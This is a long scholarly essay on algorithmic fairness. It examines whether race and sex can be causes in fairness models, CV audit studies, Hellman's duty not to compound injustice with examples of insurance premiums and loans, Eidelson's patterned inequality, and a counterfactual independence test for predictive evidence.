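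More data on the same people may not settle such disputes. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) took a well-known dataset about adults' incomes and applied three procedures for inferring causal arrows from data. Depending on the procedure, paths that matter for fairness appeared, disappeared or remained unresolved. Their paper, *Causal Humility*, distinguishes doubts about missing causes or the direction of an arrow, which better evidence may reduce, from moral disagreement about whether a path is legitimate, which may remain even when people agree about the causes.

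Zanna and colleagues worry most about how organizations use such results. An analyst may find no path from race to a decision in one model, and someone may later report that race has no effect. They propose *Causal Cards*, documents that record a model's assumptions and omissions and how far its conclusions change under other plausible models. They also want organizations to accept "we cannot tell" as a legitimate finding and to match the strength of their actions to the strength of the evidence. This would make unjustified confidence easier to spot, but a record of assumptions does not tell a court how to rule on bail when it must decide the same day.

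Kusner and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that even perfect experiments could not fully test a model's equations, and that people should treat the equations as provisional conjectures. The statistician Philip Dawid has gone further and called some counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, although Silva notes that even Dawid accepts they have uses. A further dispute is whether a model can coherently change a person's race at all.

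One practical response is to look for conclusions that hold in every plausible model. Suppose the lender knows only that race adds between 4 and 10 to income, and it still requires an income of 45. On any estimate in that range, members of the disadvantaged race who earn between 41 and 45 would have got a loan if they had belonged to the other race, and those who earn less than 35 would not. The uncertainty matters only for people who earn between 35 and 41, including the applicant who earns 38. For them, the lender would need to find out how much of the gap comes from where people live.

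## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

Better data would help the lender estimate what the applicant who earns 38 would have earned if they were of another race. But some statisticians doubt that race can be a cause at all. Some philosophers and legal scholars question whether a model can change a person's race or sex without changing other facts about them.

### No causation without manipulation

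In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland objected to treating attributes such as race as causes. A drug can be a cause because the same patient could have taken it or not. Holland thought that a person whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit", so there would be no single person whose outcomes could be compared. He and Donald Rubin summed up this view in the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

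The worry is that an experiment that changes someone's race may be impossible to define, not just impractical to run. We may not force people to smoke, but we know what such an experiment would look like. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) explains why manipulation matters in principle. An experiment separates a cause from mere evidence by varying one thing and keeping the rest the same. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, we could not tell whether their race caused a lender to refuse them or only indicated the sort of person the lender refuses.

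Not every imaginable manipulation helps much. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi described altering a fetus's genes so that the child would belong to a different race, understood biologically. But a candidate who suspects that an employer discriminated against her last week is asking about that decision, not about how her whole life would have gone with different genes. In that other life, she might never have applied for the job.

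### Changing the name on a CV

In 2011, James Greiner and Rubin proposed studying *perceived* race instead, because an experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had already done this in 2004, when they sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but not perceived that way by respondents. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) adds that employers also responded more to the quality of a CV when the name sounded white.

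Kusner and colleagues defended counterfactual fairness by pointing out that experimenters can vary one aspect of race, such as how people perceive it. But in their models, race also affects grades and incomes. Weinberger observes that earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from getting qualifications, which the current employer's perception of the candidate's race cannot explain.

A test of perceived race is especially likely to miss the effects of race when an algorithm makes the decision. Suppose a bail tool uses only age, prior arrests and address. Because it receives no name or photograph, the test would find no discrimination, no matter how much race had affected the arrests. A critic could say that the address reveals race too, but would then have to explain which inputs are signs of race and which are facts in their own right.

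*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with illegal discrimination, which could decide court cases. According to Mossé and colleagues, Hu summarized evidence that even a name can change how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience. The 50% gap includes these changes in interpretation, so they don't invalidate the experiment, but they make it hard to say that employers reacted to race *and nothing else*.

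### Ninety-five defendants

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how New York treats white men. She objects to such tests on conceptual rather than practical grounds, because treating race as something an experimenter can add or remove requires reducing it to its outward signs, such as skin colour.

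Most social scientists say they reject that picture. They think race is *socially constructed*, meaning that practices such as slavery, colonization and segregation made certain physical differences matter, and that institutions continue to make them matter. On Kohler-Hausmann's version of this view, a person's race is a position in that system of social relations.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the problem with a series of robbery stings run by the federal drug agency. None of the 95 defendants in 18 New York cases was white. A court refused even to order the government to hand over its records, partly because the defendants could not identify a white person with a similar past who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and had not drawn the agents' attention. If a fair comparison requires the same criminal record, neighbourhood and willingness to commit robbery, it is unclear where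 the matching should stop. She argues that nobody can decide this without an account of how these factors differ by race and a moral theory of what fairness requires given those differences. Beigang's matched samples raise the same difficulty.

She therefore regards discrimination as a *thick ethical concept*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, like chivalry or piety. In her view, an act is discriminatory if it relies on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Studies that change names on CVs can still provide evidence of discrimination, because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials should get the same treatment. She does not supply a moral theory of what is objectionable, so a judge who accepted her argument would still not know how to rule on the stings.

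### Mathematics degrees and the meaning of sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the argument into an objection to causal diagrams. An arrow in a diagram connects two separate things, one of which causes the other, as when a rock hits a window and the window breaks. A *constitutive* relation, by contrast, holds between a thing and whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not change the water's properties, because what remains is no longer water.

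They use religion to extend the distinction to social groups. A particular Catholic may skip Mass or doubt that the Pope is infallible. But if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, it would be strange to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and still had all its other effects. Causal models require a similar assumption, called *modularity*, that one mechanism can be altered without altering the others.

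One example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. Judea Pearl's causal diagram has one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path through choice of department. He treats the direct effect as the discrimination.

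Suppose mathematics admits 60% of its applicants and English admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to mathematics, and everyone else applies to English, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst keeps each applicant's choice of department fixed and imagines changing the sex stated on their form. Nobody's result changes, so the direct effect is zero, and the whole gap of 24 percentage points arises through choice of department.

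Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics is "a male-y thing". More men apply to study it, and people associate it with men. If such facts are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society, an analyst cannot treat them as separate effects of sex and hold them fixed. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, both sex and mathematics would mean something different, and admissions officers might react differently to an applicant's sex. The same goes for race if living in a poor, segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to be black in a particular city.

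The objection is strong against estimates of large changes, such as how race would affect people if black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white ones. It is weaker against changing the sex on one applicant's form, which leaves the reputation of mathematics as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that researchers care about individual cases only as evidence of general relations. That may be true of researchers, but a woman the university rejected may only want to know whether it would have accepted the same application from a man.

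They also argue that the "direct" effect of sex gets its moral importance from the patterns of social treatment that the diagram separates from it. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them acts badly, but this is not what we usually mean by discrimination. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways, rejecting them would be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is.

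This explains well why sex and race deserve protection and earlobes do not, but it does not prove that the patterns are *part of* sex or race. Someone could hold that race consists of appearance and ancestry, that society treats people badly because of them, and that this bad treatment is why the law should protect race. Mossé and colleagues call this "thin" constructionism. "Thick" constructionism holds that social conditions help make up a person's race. A thin constructionist can accept the point about earlobes and still treat race as a cause of the patterns.

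### Proxies for race

Machine learning makes the disagreement more pressing because its tools find many facts that correlate with race. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, considers when a decision based on such a fact is a decision based on race. The usual approach is to work out which facts are effects of race and which of those effects matter. Hu thinks this approach cannot get started, and that a constructivist theory of race answers the question.

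Suppose a lender in a segregated city uses an applicant's address. A thick constructionist could say, without tracing any causes, that the lender is already acting on race, because living in certain districts is part of how society places people in a race.

The problem with this view is that income, schooling and arrest records may be part of race in the same sense, and then nearly every useful prediction would be based on race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on a social category is not always wrong, so their view does not require a ban on using all of these facts. But the lender still needs a moral reason for using income and not address, just as it needed one to sort causal paths into fair and unfair.

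### Which Nora

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow a person's race to be changed in a model. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists think race depends on history and power, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary it separately from these. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which fits the model but is scientifically outdated. The argument hastily assumes that a fact created by society cannot vary from one person to the next while the society stays the same. Citizenship is a counterexample, since governments created it and regularly change it for individuals.

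Their second argument does not depend on a theory of race. On a standard account by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. But similarity is vague. For example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, but a world in which he pressed the button and it failed would be much more like ours than one in which a nuclear war followed.

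Kasirzadeh and Smart apply this to Nora, a Latina applicant whom an algorithm rejects. Whether it would have accepted her if she had not been Latina may depend on what else about her would have been different. If she had the same address, school and income, the algorithm might still reject her. If she had those that a white woman from a similar family would probably have had, it might accept her.

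The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and so found sex discrimination. The dissenters instead held his sexual orientation constant and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

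Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that, before using such counterfactuals, designers answer a list of questions, including whom they consulted about what race is, how they chose the similarity criteria, and what gets lost when race becomes a variable. Answering these questions would make the choice between the two Noras explicit, but designers would still have to make it.

### Signals of race

Weinberger thinks that critics and defenders have both misdescribed the CV experiments. The experimenter changes a *signal*, the name on the CV, which matters because it normally tracks a category, race. Let C be the category, S the signal and Y the outcome, and suppose that S is usually s when C is c, and s′ when C is c′. The experimenter changes S from s to s′ and observes whether Y changes. The name is not part of race, and the applicant's race stays the same throughout.

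He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth far more than near-perfect copies, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But one could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label affects the price because buyers take it as a sign of authenticity. A category can therefore be a social creation and still be distinct from its signs, as authenticity is distinct from the label.

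Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples to argue against her. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the point, because people make way for Royals rather than for capes. Weinberger agrees, but adds that putting a cape on a commoner would be an excellent way to find out whether people treat Royals differently.

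Appearance can signal race, as names can. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops during the day with stops at night, when officers can rarely see a driver's race. If black drivers made up 40% of stops by day and 30% at night, and similar people were driving at both times, this would suggest that officers were reacting to race.

Weinberger acknowledges that the method fails in some cases. After a 2016 presidential debate, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, copying every word and gesture. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original. This does not show that viewers had treated Clinton fairly, because people interpret a man's constant smiling differently from a woman's. A better test would change the smiles too, and then perhaps the tone of voice and the jokes. If the list of signals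 has no end, changing a person's sex cannot be distinguished from changing everything about them.

Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger has to treat university, class and subordination as mere signals, which abandons thick constructionism. The objection seems too strong for a CV study, where only the name has to be a signal. It is more serious for a bail tool, because an address may signal race but is also a fact about where a person lives and what the police do there, and it is hard to change the signal and these circumstances separately.

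He also argues that the law needs some causal notion of race. Without one, we could not distinguish an employer who rejects a candidate because of race from one who dislikes the candidate. Kohler-Hausmann could distinguish the two by what the rejection means in a racially divided society. But a candidate who would have been rejected whatever their race has a much weaker claim to have suffered discrimination personally, even if the society is unjust.

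### One component at a time

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks" that may include skin colour, dialect, names and neighbourhood. A researcher can vary one of these and report its effect without claiming to have measured the effect of race as a whole. This approach suits algorithms because an auditor can change a single input and run the tool again.

Weinberger complains that the metaphor does not explain why a particular change is relevant. An experimenter replaces a name with one that suggests a different race, not with just any other name. Another problem is that components can combine. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a black-sounding name or an address in a black district. If an applicant has both, an auditor who varied one component at a time would find no effect, although changing both would get the applicant the loan.

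Mossé and colleagues try to connect the components of race or sex with the whole. They describe a bird trained to peck at anything red. We can say that the bird pecks at an object because the object is crimson or, more generally, because it is red. No model should include both as separate causes, since an object can't change from red to blue and stay crimson. But we can use two models, one of shades and one of colours, with a rule stating which shades count as which colour. The rule is satisfactory if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird.

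Race can then be a cause in a general model while names, schools and neighbourhoods are causes in a detailed one. Modularity only has to hold within each model, so thick constructionism no longer rules out a causal model. This answers the formal objection in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's paper.

Whether an estimate of the effect of race is useful depends on how people respond to different signals of race. Suppose changing the name "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV lowers an applicant's chance of a callback from 9% to 6%, but changing Harvard to Howard, a historically black university, lowers it to 8%. Both changes make the applicant seem more likely to be black, but their effects differ, so there may be no single effect of race to report. Mossé and colleagues accept that this might be true of race. They also note that a CV with only the name changed may describe very few real people, in which case a researcher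 needs a moral reason for caring about the comparison.

### Which causal definitions survive

The positions have different consequences for the definitions that computer scientists have proposed.

| Position | Causal tests of fairness it leaves standing |
| --- | --- |
| Attributes cannot be causes (Holland) | Tests that vary the decision instead of race, such as counterfactual equalized odds |
| Perceived race can be a cause (Greiner and Rubin) | Tests of how a decision maker reacts to a name, photograph or other proxy |
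| Race is a bundle of components (Sen and Wasow) | Proxy and path-specific tests, reported separately for each component |
| Signals of race can vary (Weinberger) | Path-specific tests, where one can list the signals |
| Social patterns are part of race and sex (Kohler-Hausmann, Hu) | None that isolates race or sex; experiments remain as evidence |
| Race summarizes detailed facts (Mossé and colleagues) | Potentially all, if different ways of changing race have similar effects |

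Holland's objection does not apply to counterfactual equalized odds, because that criterion varies the admission decision, which a college can make either way. Counterfactual fairness is harder to defend against the objection because it requires a lender to imagine an applicant with a different income as well as a different race. That is a much larger change than altering only the race an employer perceives or a name signals.

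Path-specific fairness fits Weinberger's account better, since a researcher can vary the signals on one path without changing qualifications. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies most strongly to this approach, because the approach depends on separating the direct influence of race from its other influences. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that these methods still switch race on and off at the top of the causal diagram.

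Causal equal protection may survive in a modified form. A thick constructionist could still let income change along with race, arguing that low income is part of how a society places people in a race. Age would stay fixed when a person's religion changed, since being young is not part of being Muslim. Di Bello and colleagues' verdicts would still hold, but the reasons for them would no longer be causal.

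The critics can also still use some counterfactuals. Mossé and colleagues distinguish changing a person's category from changing the norms that define it. In their example, a child named Oona isn't allowed by her parents to watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or whether they would if society had different ideas about childhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want diagrams that help with the second kind of question by showing how the meaning of a group would change if some of its constitutive features did.

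Loi and colleagues, in *Evidence Without Injustice*, likewise take seriously the objection to treating race as something that can be changed while the rest of a person stays the same. They imagine removing the injustice, rather than changing anyone's race, and ask whether the same facts would still be good evidence. A court could apply this test to a defendant's address without deciding who the defendant would have been as a member of another race, but it would have to judge where crime would occur in a city without segregation.

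## The duty not to compound earlier injustice

Deborah Hellman also thinks that past injustice should affect how people use predictions. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argued for a general duty not to make an earlier wrong worse through a later decision. Her principle does not require anyone to imagine a city without segregation. She applied it to predictive tools in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020).

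Past injustice may create other duties, such as building fairer institutions or compensating victims. The duty not to compound injustice applies even to people who had no part in the original wrong, whenever they deal with someone who suffered it.

### Amy's premium

On this view, a decision maker carries an earlier wrong forward as follows:

1. Someone wrongs a person, and the wrong leaves that person with a certain trait.
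2. The trait accurately predicts an outcome, such as death or default.
3. The decision maker treats the person worse because of the trait.
4. The person ends up worse off than the original wrong had left them.

In Hellman's main example, Amy's partner has abused her. Abuse victims are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and leaving does not remove the danger, because abusers are especially likely to kill women who leave. A life insurer that matches premiums to risk will charge Amy more, so the abuse now costs her money as well. Hellman had examined this practice in a 1997 law review article, asking whether "actuarially fair" premiums are really fair.

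She chose the word "compound" because a compound is a mixture and to compound a problem is to make it worse. The extra cost to Amy results from a mixture of what her partner did and what the insurer does. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, discusses an example from Hellman's 2018 chapter that shows why both conditions matter. An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. This makes the effects of the robbery worse, but it compounds the injustice only if the entrepreneur opened the shop because of the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties.

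More accurate data would not help Amy, because her risk really is higher and a better model would only measure it more precisely. By contrast, if sexist managers give women poor reviews for good work, a company can improve its predictions by correcting the reviews. Treating people with the same risk alike would not help Amy either, since the insurer already does that.

### Darnell's loan

In Hellman's lending case, Darnell has a name that sounds black. Employers interview him less often than similarly qualified white applicants and are less likely to hire him when they do, so he earns less than he otherwise would. If a lender turns him down because of his income, discrimination in hiring also stops him from buying a house.

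Suppose the lender notices that its income rule excludes many black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors. It settles on credit history, health and marital status, which may be effects of the same discrimination. Low pay can damage a person's credit, the stress of discrimination can damage their health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Hellman thinks machine learning might find predictors that depend less on injustice, but only if its users explicitly direct it to look for them.

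Amy's insurer uses the fact that she is a victim, whereas Darnell's lender uses only the effects of what happened to him. Hellman thinks acting on the *immediate* effects of a wrong is enough to compound it. She gives the example of Aliyah, a job applicant who lacks skills because her school got less than its fair share of public money. The employer is less responsible for this than the state, but the employer decides which skills to require and how much they count.

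It is unclear how directly a fact must result from an injustice for the duty to apply. Darnell's marital status may depend on his salary, which depends on how employers treated him, so it is two steps away from the discrimination. If that is close enough, the duty will cover a great many facts about people.

The principle avoids the dispute about whether race and sex can be causes. Hellman claims that injustice lowers women's incomes, and says this is different from claiming that being female lowers them. Darnell's lender needs to know whether discrimination reduced his pay, but does not have to imagine him as a white man.

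### How much the reason weighs

If a decision would compound an injustice, that is a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose your partner abuses you and was himself abused earlier. Leaving him would add to the harm he has suffered. Hellman thinks you may leave anyway, though his history might be a reason to give him time to get help. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the principle may help only applicants who narrowly miss the standard.

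This partly answers the worry that the principle condemns too much. Income, education, health and criminal records all reflect injustice to some extent, so a ban on using them would stop a hospital from choosing surgeons by skill. If compounding injustice is only one reason among others, the hospital can insist on skill, while a shop may have to reconsider rejecting Aliyah. But Hellman does not explain how to weigh that reason against the others. She thinks it is decisive in Amy's case, but the principle gives an insurer who disagrees little reason to change its mind.

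She finds a similar balance in American discrimination law. If an employer's test excludes black applicants disproportionately, the employer may have to show that the test is a business necessity. She thinks this helps eliminate practices that compound injustice without a good enough reason.

### Finding the victims and sharing the cost

Amy's insurer knows that she is a victim, but a lender often has only statistics about groups. Suppose a lender refuses 100 black applicants because of their incomes, and research suggests that 40 of them would have earned enough without discrimination, but the lender cannot tell which ones. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against a decision is stronger the more likely the decision is to compound an injustice. The lender therefore has some reason to reconsider all 100 refusals, though a weaker one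 in each case than if it knew that discrimination had lowered the applicant's income.

This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it makes the duty less personal. If the lender relaxed its rule for all 100, it would also benefit 60 people who had not lost a loan through hiring discrimination. Some white applicants may also have low incomes because of injustice, such as domestic violence, but the lender may have no statistics that show it.

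Hellman argues that an insurer decides whether to add to the effects of abuse, even though it is not responsible for the abuse itself. She suggests spreading the extra cost of insuring victims among all customers. Suppose 1,000 women each want $100,000 of life insurance for a year. Of these, 980 have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that year, and 20 are abuse victims with a 5 in 1,000 chance. If we ignore the insurer's expenses, premiums based on risk would be $500 for the victims and $100 for the other women. A single premium of $108 would raise the same amount, so the other women would pay $8 more and the victims $392 less.

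A single insurer might not be able to sustain this, because its other customers could switch to a rival that charged them $100. If half of them left, the premium would have to rise to about $116, giving more of them a reason to leave. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be needed. An article she cites counted 42 US states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

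Spreading the cost is harder in lending. A bank that accepts riskier borrowers could charge all its borrowers more interest, but some of them will have low incomes because of injustice too.

### Eidelson's prisoner

Eidelson, a legal scholar, agrees that there can be something wrong with accurate decisions but doubts that compounding explains it. He thinks Hellman's examples are persuasive for other reasons.

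One is that Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own. Many people think it is worse to harm someone in that position, whether the cause was injustice or bad luck. Hellman describes a prisoner, Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and is now asking for parole. Holding that history against him may seem harsh, even if it predicts reoffending and nobody wronged him. She allows that there may also be a duty not to compound misfortune, but she is more confident of the duty not to compound injustice.

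Another explanation for the unease is that the insurer makes use of the abuse, and so may appear to find it acceptable. Eidelson notes that the same unease can arise when a decision compounds little or no injustice. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy black woman who recently immigrated from Africa, because black applicants in general have had worse opportunities and are less qualified. She has suffered little racial injustice herself, so the employer has little to compound, but the decision seems to express acceptance of the racial inequality.

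Eidelson then looks for a case without these features. In Hellman's 2018 chapter, a state wants to release low-risk prisoners early and knows that a history of child abuse predicts reoffending. Hellman thinks the state has a strong reason not to use that history. In Eidelson's variation, the state instead uses a personality test that measures a tendency to violence. One prisoner does badly on the test but would have done better if nobody had abused him as a child. The state is not interested in abuse, and the trait would predict violence even if nobody were abused. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are just as dangerous, badly off and responsible for their situation.

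Under Hellman's principle, the state still compounds an injustice, because the test result is an effect of the abuse. Eidelson compares the state with an entrepreneur who knows about the robbery but opens a shop for ordinary commercial reasons. Hellman does not think the entrepreneur compounds an injustice, yet the robbery plays no more part in the entrepreneur's reasoning than the abuse does in the state's. Eidelson reports that Hellman maintained her view in a published reply and suggested that their intuitions might simply differ here.

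She could point out that the state would have released the prisoner if nobody had abused him, whereas the entrepreneur would have opened the shop even if nobody had robbed the competitor. So the abuse harms the prisoner again through the state's decision. But if an illness had given another prisoner the same personality, the illness would also harm him through the state's decision. We would still need to know why the state should treat the two men differently.

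### Patterned inequality

Eidelson would pay more attention to how decisions affect society in the future. He calls inequality *patterned* when it follows socially important lines such as race or sex. Two cities could have the same numbers of rich and poor people, but in the first most of the poor are black, while in the second wealth is unrelated to race. Eidelson thinks the first city has problems that the second does not. Employers there can use race as a rough guide to skill. Black people who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the employers' guess more accurate. If their friends and neighbours are poor too, fewer people can help them find work. Stigma also makes other people less sympathetic, which Eidelson illustrates by comparing American responses to crack in black communities and to opioids in white ones.

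Even an employer that knew who would do a job best would reinforce existing inequalities of opportunity by hiring those people, because people with better opportunities tend to become better qualified. Real predictions are likely to reinforce these inequalities more, because the best future workers from a disadvantaged group often have less in common with other top performers and so look less promising than they are.

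This objection does not require identifying a victim, and it would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen by accident. It also covers rules that do not compound injustice. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court recognized a claim of sex discrimination against minimum height requirements for prison guards. Such requirements keep many women out of the job, even though nobody wronged women by making them shorter than men on average.

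Because the objection concerns consequences, it can count against helping people. Suppose a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria to accept more black applicants, and many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. Racial inequality could then get worse, as in Liu and colleagues' model of lending, in which case Eidelson would prefer the original criteria.

Eidelson's theory is less able to explain individual complaints. Suppose Aliyah had a white classmate who left the same school with the same poor skills. Hellman's principle gives an employer the same reason to reconsider both of them. Eidelson's argument favours Aliyah, because hiring her would do more to change the racial pattern. He accepts that discrimination law may leave out people who are just as badly off, and that his objection is not that the applicant was personally wronged. This is a plausible basis for a law. But Amy seems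 to have a complaint of her own, and Eidelson can explain it only by appealing to how badly off she already is and to what the higher premium expresses.

A lender could take both concerns seriously, and in Darnell's case they support the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither problem is new, but that algorithms may extend both to many more decisions.

### Harming people who are already worse off

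Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, proposes a different duty, not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. In one of his examples, which appears in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), a society unjustly pressures women into taking more parental leave than men, and employers then prefer men because they take less leave. The employers compound an injustice, but they also harm women who are already unjustly worse off. He expects the two duties to coincide in most cases.

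The two accounts may have different implications if Amy is rich and, despite the abuse, better off than almost everyone else. Charging her more would still compound the injustice, but it would not harm someone who is worse off than others. Many people would probably still object to making her pay for having had a violent partner, which favours Hellman's principle. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice may also be involved. That duty could explain the objection, but including it brings his account closer to hers.

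Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also argues that decisions made with algorithms would rarely violate some versions of the duty. A version that applied only to people whose reason for acting was the injustice itself could have this result, since a lender whose model contained incomes but no record of discrimination would never violate it. Hellman's duty covers such a lender because it includes the effects of injustice, but Eidelson finds this part of the duty the hardest to accept.

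### Patrols and cameras

Loi and colleagues offer a narrower test in *Evidence Without Injustice*, starting from their comparison of two police forces. One is guided by past crime records and the other by current footage from evenly placed cameras. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have contributed to higher rates of violent crime.

Loi and colleagues argue that Hellman's principle cannot distinguish between the two police forces. Whether the police use the cameras or the predictions, injustice helped to produce the crime, the police act on the crime, and the extra policing harms people whom the injustice has already harmed.

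Hellman could reply that both forces have a reason to hold back, but that the second has a stronger reason to act because somebody may need help immediately. Her principle allows other reasons to outweigh the duty. This reply would be weaker if the patrols prevented as many crimes as the cameras helped to stop. If the predictions still seemed more troubling then, something else would have to explain why.

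Lazar and Stone's principle does not explain the difference, and Loi and colleagues reject two other explanations. The first is that predictions fail to respect people's capacity to choose. But the patrols follow predictions about places, not individuals. Many people would also be less troubled by a court that predicted reoffending from stress hormones than by one that used income and zip code, although neither tool considers defendants' choices. The second is that the cameras respond to actual crimes, whereas the patrols would go to the same places even if no crime happened. But officers who patrol a busy station would also be there without any crime, and few people find that unfair. Feedback loops in crime records are also a problem, but better records could reduce them without removing the difference.

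Their own answer is the *counterfactual independence test*. It considers whether evidence would still be informative in a nearby possible world, meaning one much like ours but without the relevant injustice. A decision maker applies it as follows:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and judge whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
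4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

In many minority neighbourhoods, past crime predicts future crime because redlining and segregation led to disinvestment, poor schools, scarce jobs and concentrated poverty. Loi and colleagues think that without this history crime would probably be more evenly spread and past locations would be a poor guide to future ones, so the records fail the test. Video passes because a camera would record a robbery equally well in a just city. Some crime records also pass. Thieves like crowded stations because people there are distracted, and a series of break-ins on one street may mean another is likely soon.

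Eidelson made a similar distinction in 2021. He argued that using a criterion doesn't exploit an injustice if the criterion would be equally useful without that injustice, so his personality test passes. He used the point to limit Hellman's objection, whereas Loi and colleagues use it to decide which predictions need special caution. They think COMPAS would probably fail, because it relies on facts such as prior arrests and employment. A tool might pass if it used only the seriousness of the current offence, credible threats and statements of intent to flee.

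### Denying treatment and offering help

A failed test counts against *punitive* uses of the evidence, such as sending patrols or restricting someone's liberty, but in favour of *supportive* uses. A city could respond to the same crime records with street lighting or community mediation. If injustice has made diabetes more common in a minority community, a hospital has an extra reason to offer its members a prevention programme. Evidence that passes the test may support either kind of response, just as a high blood alcohol reading can lead to a penalty or to counselling.

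The distinction is not always clear. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that police officers who act like helpful neighbours can be a supportive presence, and people would then have less reason to object to using unjust crime patterns to decide where officers go.

They also apply the test to a hospital that has to ration a drug and predicts which patients will benefit:

| Why the drug may help a patient less | Result of the test | What Loi and colleagues think |
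| --- | --- | --- |
| A genetic variant affects how the body processes it | Passes | The hospital may generally use this fact |
| The patient has type 2 diabetes, partly because of injustice | Passes, because the effect on the drug is biological | The hospital may use it, but society should address the causes of diabetes |
| Low income or unstable housing makes it hard to attend appointments or store the drug | Fails | The hospital should offer help with transport or housing instead of refusing treatment |

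They accept that refusing treatment would compound injustice in both the diabetes and housing cases. But they think the cases still differ morally, because practical help can make the drug work for a patient with unstable housing but not for one with diabetes.

This last point may explain the difference better than the test does. Suppose a cheap supplement made the drug work normally in people with diabetes. Diabetes would still predict a poor response to the drug alone, as much in a just world as in ours, so the evidence would still pass the test. But refusing the drug instead of providing the supplement would seem about as bad as refusing it to someone who needed a lift to the hospital.

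A variation on Amy's case raises a similar problem. If her risk is high because her former partner may kill her, the evidence seems to fail the test, assuming the test covers wrongs by individuals. If her risk is high because his violence damaged her heart, the evidence passes, since a damaged heart would shorten her life in any world. Yet his violence raises her premium in both cases. Hellman's principle treats the two premiums alike, which seems the better result. Loi and colleagues could agree, since they allow that evidence that passes may still face other moral objections.

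### Data from a just world

Nobody can collect data from a world without structural injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only be reasonably confident about what such a world would be like, based on what we know about causes. Eyewitnesses there could almost certainly still report a suspect running from a crime. Zip codes now reflect racial differences in access to wealth, so they would probably be much less useful in that world for predicting whether people repay loans.

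Criminal records are harder to judge, and courts rely on them heavily. Loi and colleagues think the link between earlier convictions and later crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination. Eidelson thinks such a link would surely exist even without earlier injustice. Neither cites data on this point. It seems likely that some people would be more inclined to commit crimes than others even in a just society, and that their records would partly reveal it, though the link could be much weaker.

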